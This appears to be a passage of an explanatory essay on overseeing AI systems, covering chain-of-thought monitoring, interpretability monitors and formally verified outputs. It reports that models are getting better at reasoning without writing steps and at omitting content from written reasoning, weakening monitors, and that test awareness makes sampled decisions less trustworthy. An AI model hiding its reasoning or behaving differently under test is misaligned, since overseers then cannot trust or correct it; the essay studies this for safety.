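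The best remedy is to observe real use as well as run tests. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing. Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it finds failures only after they happen unless it can stop an action in time.

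### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new but fragile opportunity for safety, because a monitor can read the text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Monitoring works best when the model can't solve a problem without writing down the steps, much as most people need paper for long division, and less well if the model can do the steps internally or choose what to leave out.

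In March 2026, the second danger seemed small because OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their written reasoning. By November, OpenAI had found that better initial training and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, and that later training can increase its control over what it writes.

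The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion the next month. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes.

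According to the same article, recent models are better at leaving out particular content when told to, but still struggle to do so throughout very long reasoning. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit things in ordinary use. Still, a monitor finding nothing suspicious in the text is weaker evidence than it was a year ago. Like the lender's proxy model's explanation for a refusal, written reasoning may be sensible without giving the real reason.

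### Reading the network instead

If models write down less, overseers can try to read the network itself, which is the aim of *interpretability* research. For years Anthropic's team tried to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour, which would have been the closest replacement for reading code. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating parts of its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had already announced a similar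 change at Google DeepMind.

These tools are most useful when someone has a particular question. Lindsey notes that investigations of model misconduct often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and its internal activity is evidence of that. A code review also has to find problems that nobody suspected. Reviewers of the additive pneumonia model could do that by looking at every graph, but nobody has a complete set of graphs for a large language model. A tool may detect that the model represents its situation as a test, but it can't show that the network contains nothing else of concern.

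### Checking what the model produces

The most promising way around these problems is to check the model's output instead of vouching for the model. The clearest success is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

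Nobody had to read 17 million lines to know that the result was right. People had to check that the proof used no extra assumptions and that the statement at the end was the real Riemann hypothesis. That statement is short. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers:

if ζ(s) = 0, then s is −2, −4, −6, … or the real part of s is 1/2

The checking program accepts valid steps and rejects invalid ones regardless of how Claude found the proof, whether it wrote down its reasoning, or whether it thought someone was testing it.

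Organisations can use AI-written software in the same way. Suppose the lender asks a language model to turn its original loan policy into code. A tester can run the program on all 111,302 possible inputs and compare every decision with the policy. The lender gets back the guarantees of its old rules, and the program can't behave differently during a test. The language model plays no part once the program is in use.

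The model can also help find new rules. In the SR-Fraud study at Coinbase, rules suggested by a language model improved fraud detection after an ordinary program had tested them, but the model's untested notes led it to block far too many payments. A lender could likewise have a language model search for a better scorecard, then use a verifier to prove that a missed payment never helps an applicant. Verifiers can already prove this kind of property for small neural networks.

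An AI agent's output is often an action, which has to be checked before it takes effect. Brazil's night-time limit on bank transfers would restrict an agent with access to someone's account just as it restricts a thief. The bank can apply the limit without knowing why the agent is sending the money.

### What these checks need from people

Someone still has to state the right property to prove. A language model could have written Robodebt's formula and supplied a valid proof that it averaged incomes as instructed, and the debts would still have been unlawful. An incomplete property can be equally dangerous. If the lender requires only that its program never approve a borrower who will default, the program can meet the requirement by refusing every applicant.

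Many tasks, such as recognising harassment or flattery, have no property that a computer could check. A platform could ask a language model to write a keyword filter and then verify the filter perfectly, but the new filter would repeat the old one's mistakes. For such tasks, people have to keep judging samples of the model's decisions, even though test awareness makes some samples less trustworthy.

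Tests can also miss faults in a program with too many possible inputs to try, so people have to read at least some of the code. AI can produce code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed didn't rise.

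That is a good result, but if the number of changes doubles and the same share is reversed, the number of reversals doubles too. Companies also reverse a change only when someone notices a fault. If total review hours stay the same, each change gets half as much attention. A team can reduce reviewers' workload by having AI write smaller programs, or by proving the most important properties so that reviewers can concentrate on whether those properties are the right ones.

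### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from programs to the effects of AI on the world. Its co-authors include Clark Barrett, who helped develop the Reluplex verifier. The design has a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the AI meets the specification, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit, assuming that the world model is right.

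Suppose software proposes insulin doses for a patient whose blood glucose is 180 mg/dL. According to the world model, one unit lowers glucose by at most 50, and the specification requires glucose to stay at or above 70. The verifier accepts two units, because 180 − 2 × 50 = 80, and rejects three, which could lower glucose to 30. This guarantee doesn't depend on samples, written reasoning or understanding the network that proposed the dose.

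But if one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 60, two units will lower it by 120, to 60, which is dangerously low. The proof is still valid, but it covers only patients who fit the world model. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the general objection that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, and that descriptions of bodies, societies and other physical systems are approximate, as are the measurements that go into them.

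The mathematical results of 2026 make it less doubtful that anyone could produce proofs as large as the proposal requires. They don't answer Dickson's objection, because the Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is completely defined and needs no world model. A proof about a patient would need one, and no description of a patient is complete.

The software can partly address this by watching for signs that its world model is wrong. If glucose falls by more than 50 after one unit of insulin, the software can stop the insulin and call a nurse. This works when the important quantities are few and a sensor can measure them in time, as in ACAS Xu. It helps much less with a chatbot that advises people about their lives, because the same check would require a mathematical model of the person and a definition of harm.
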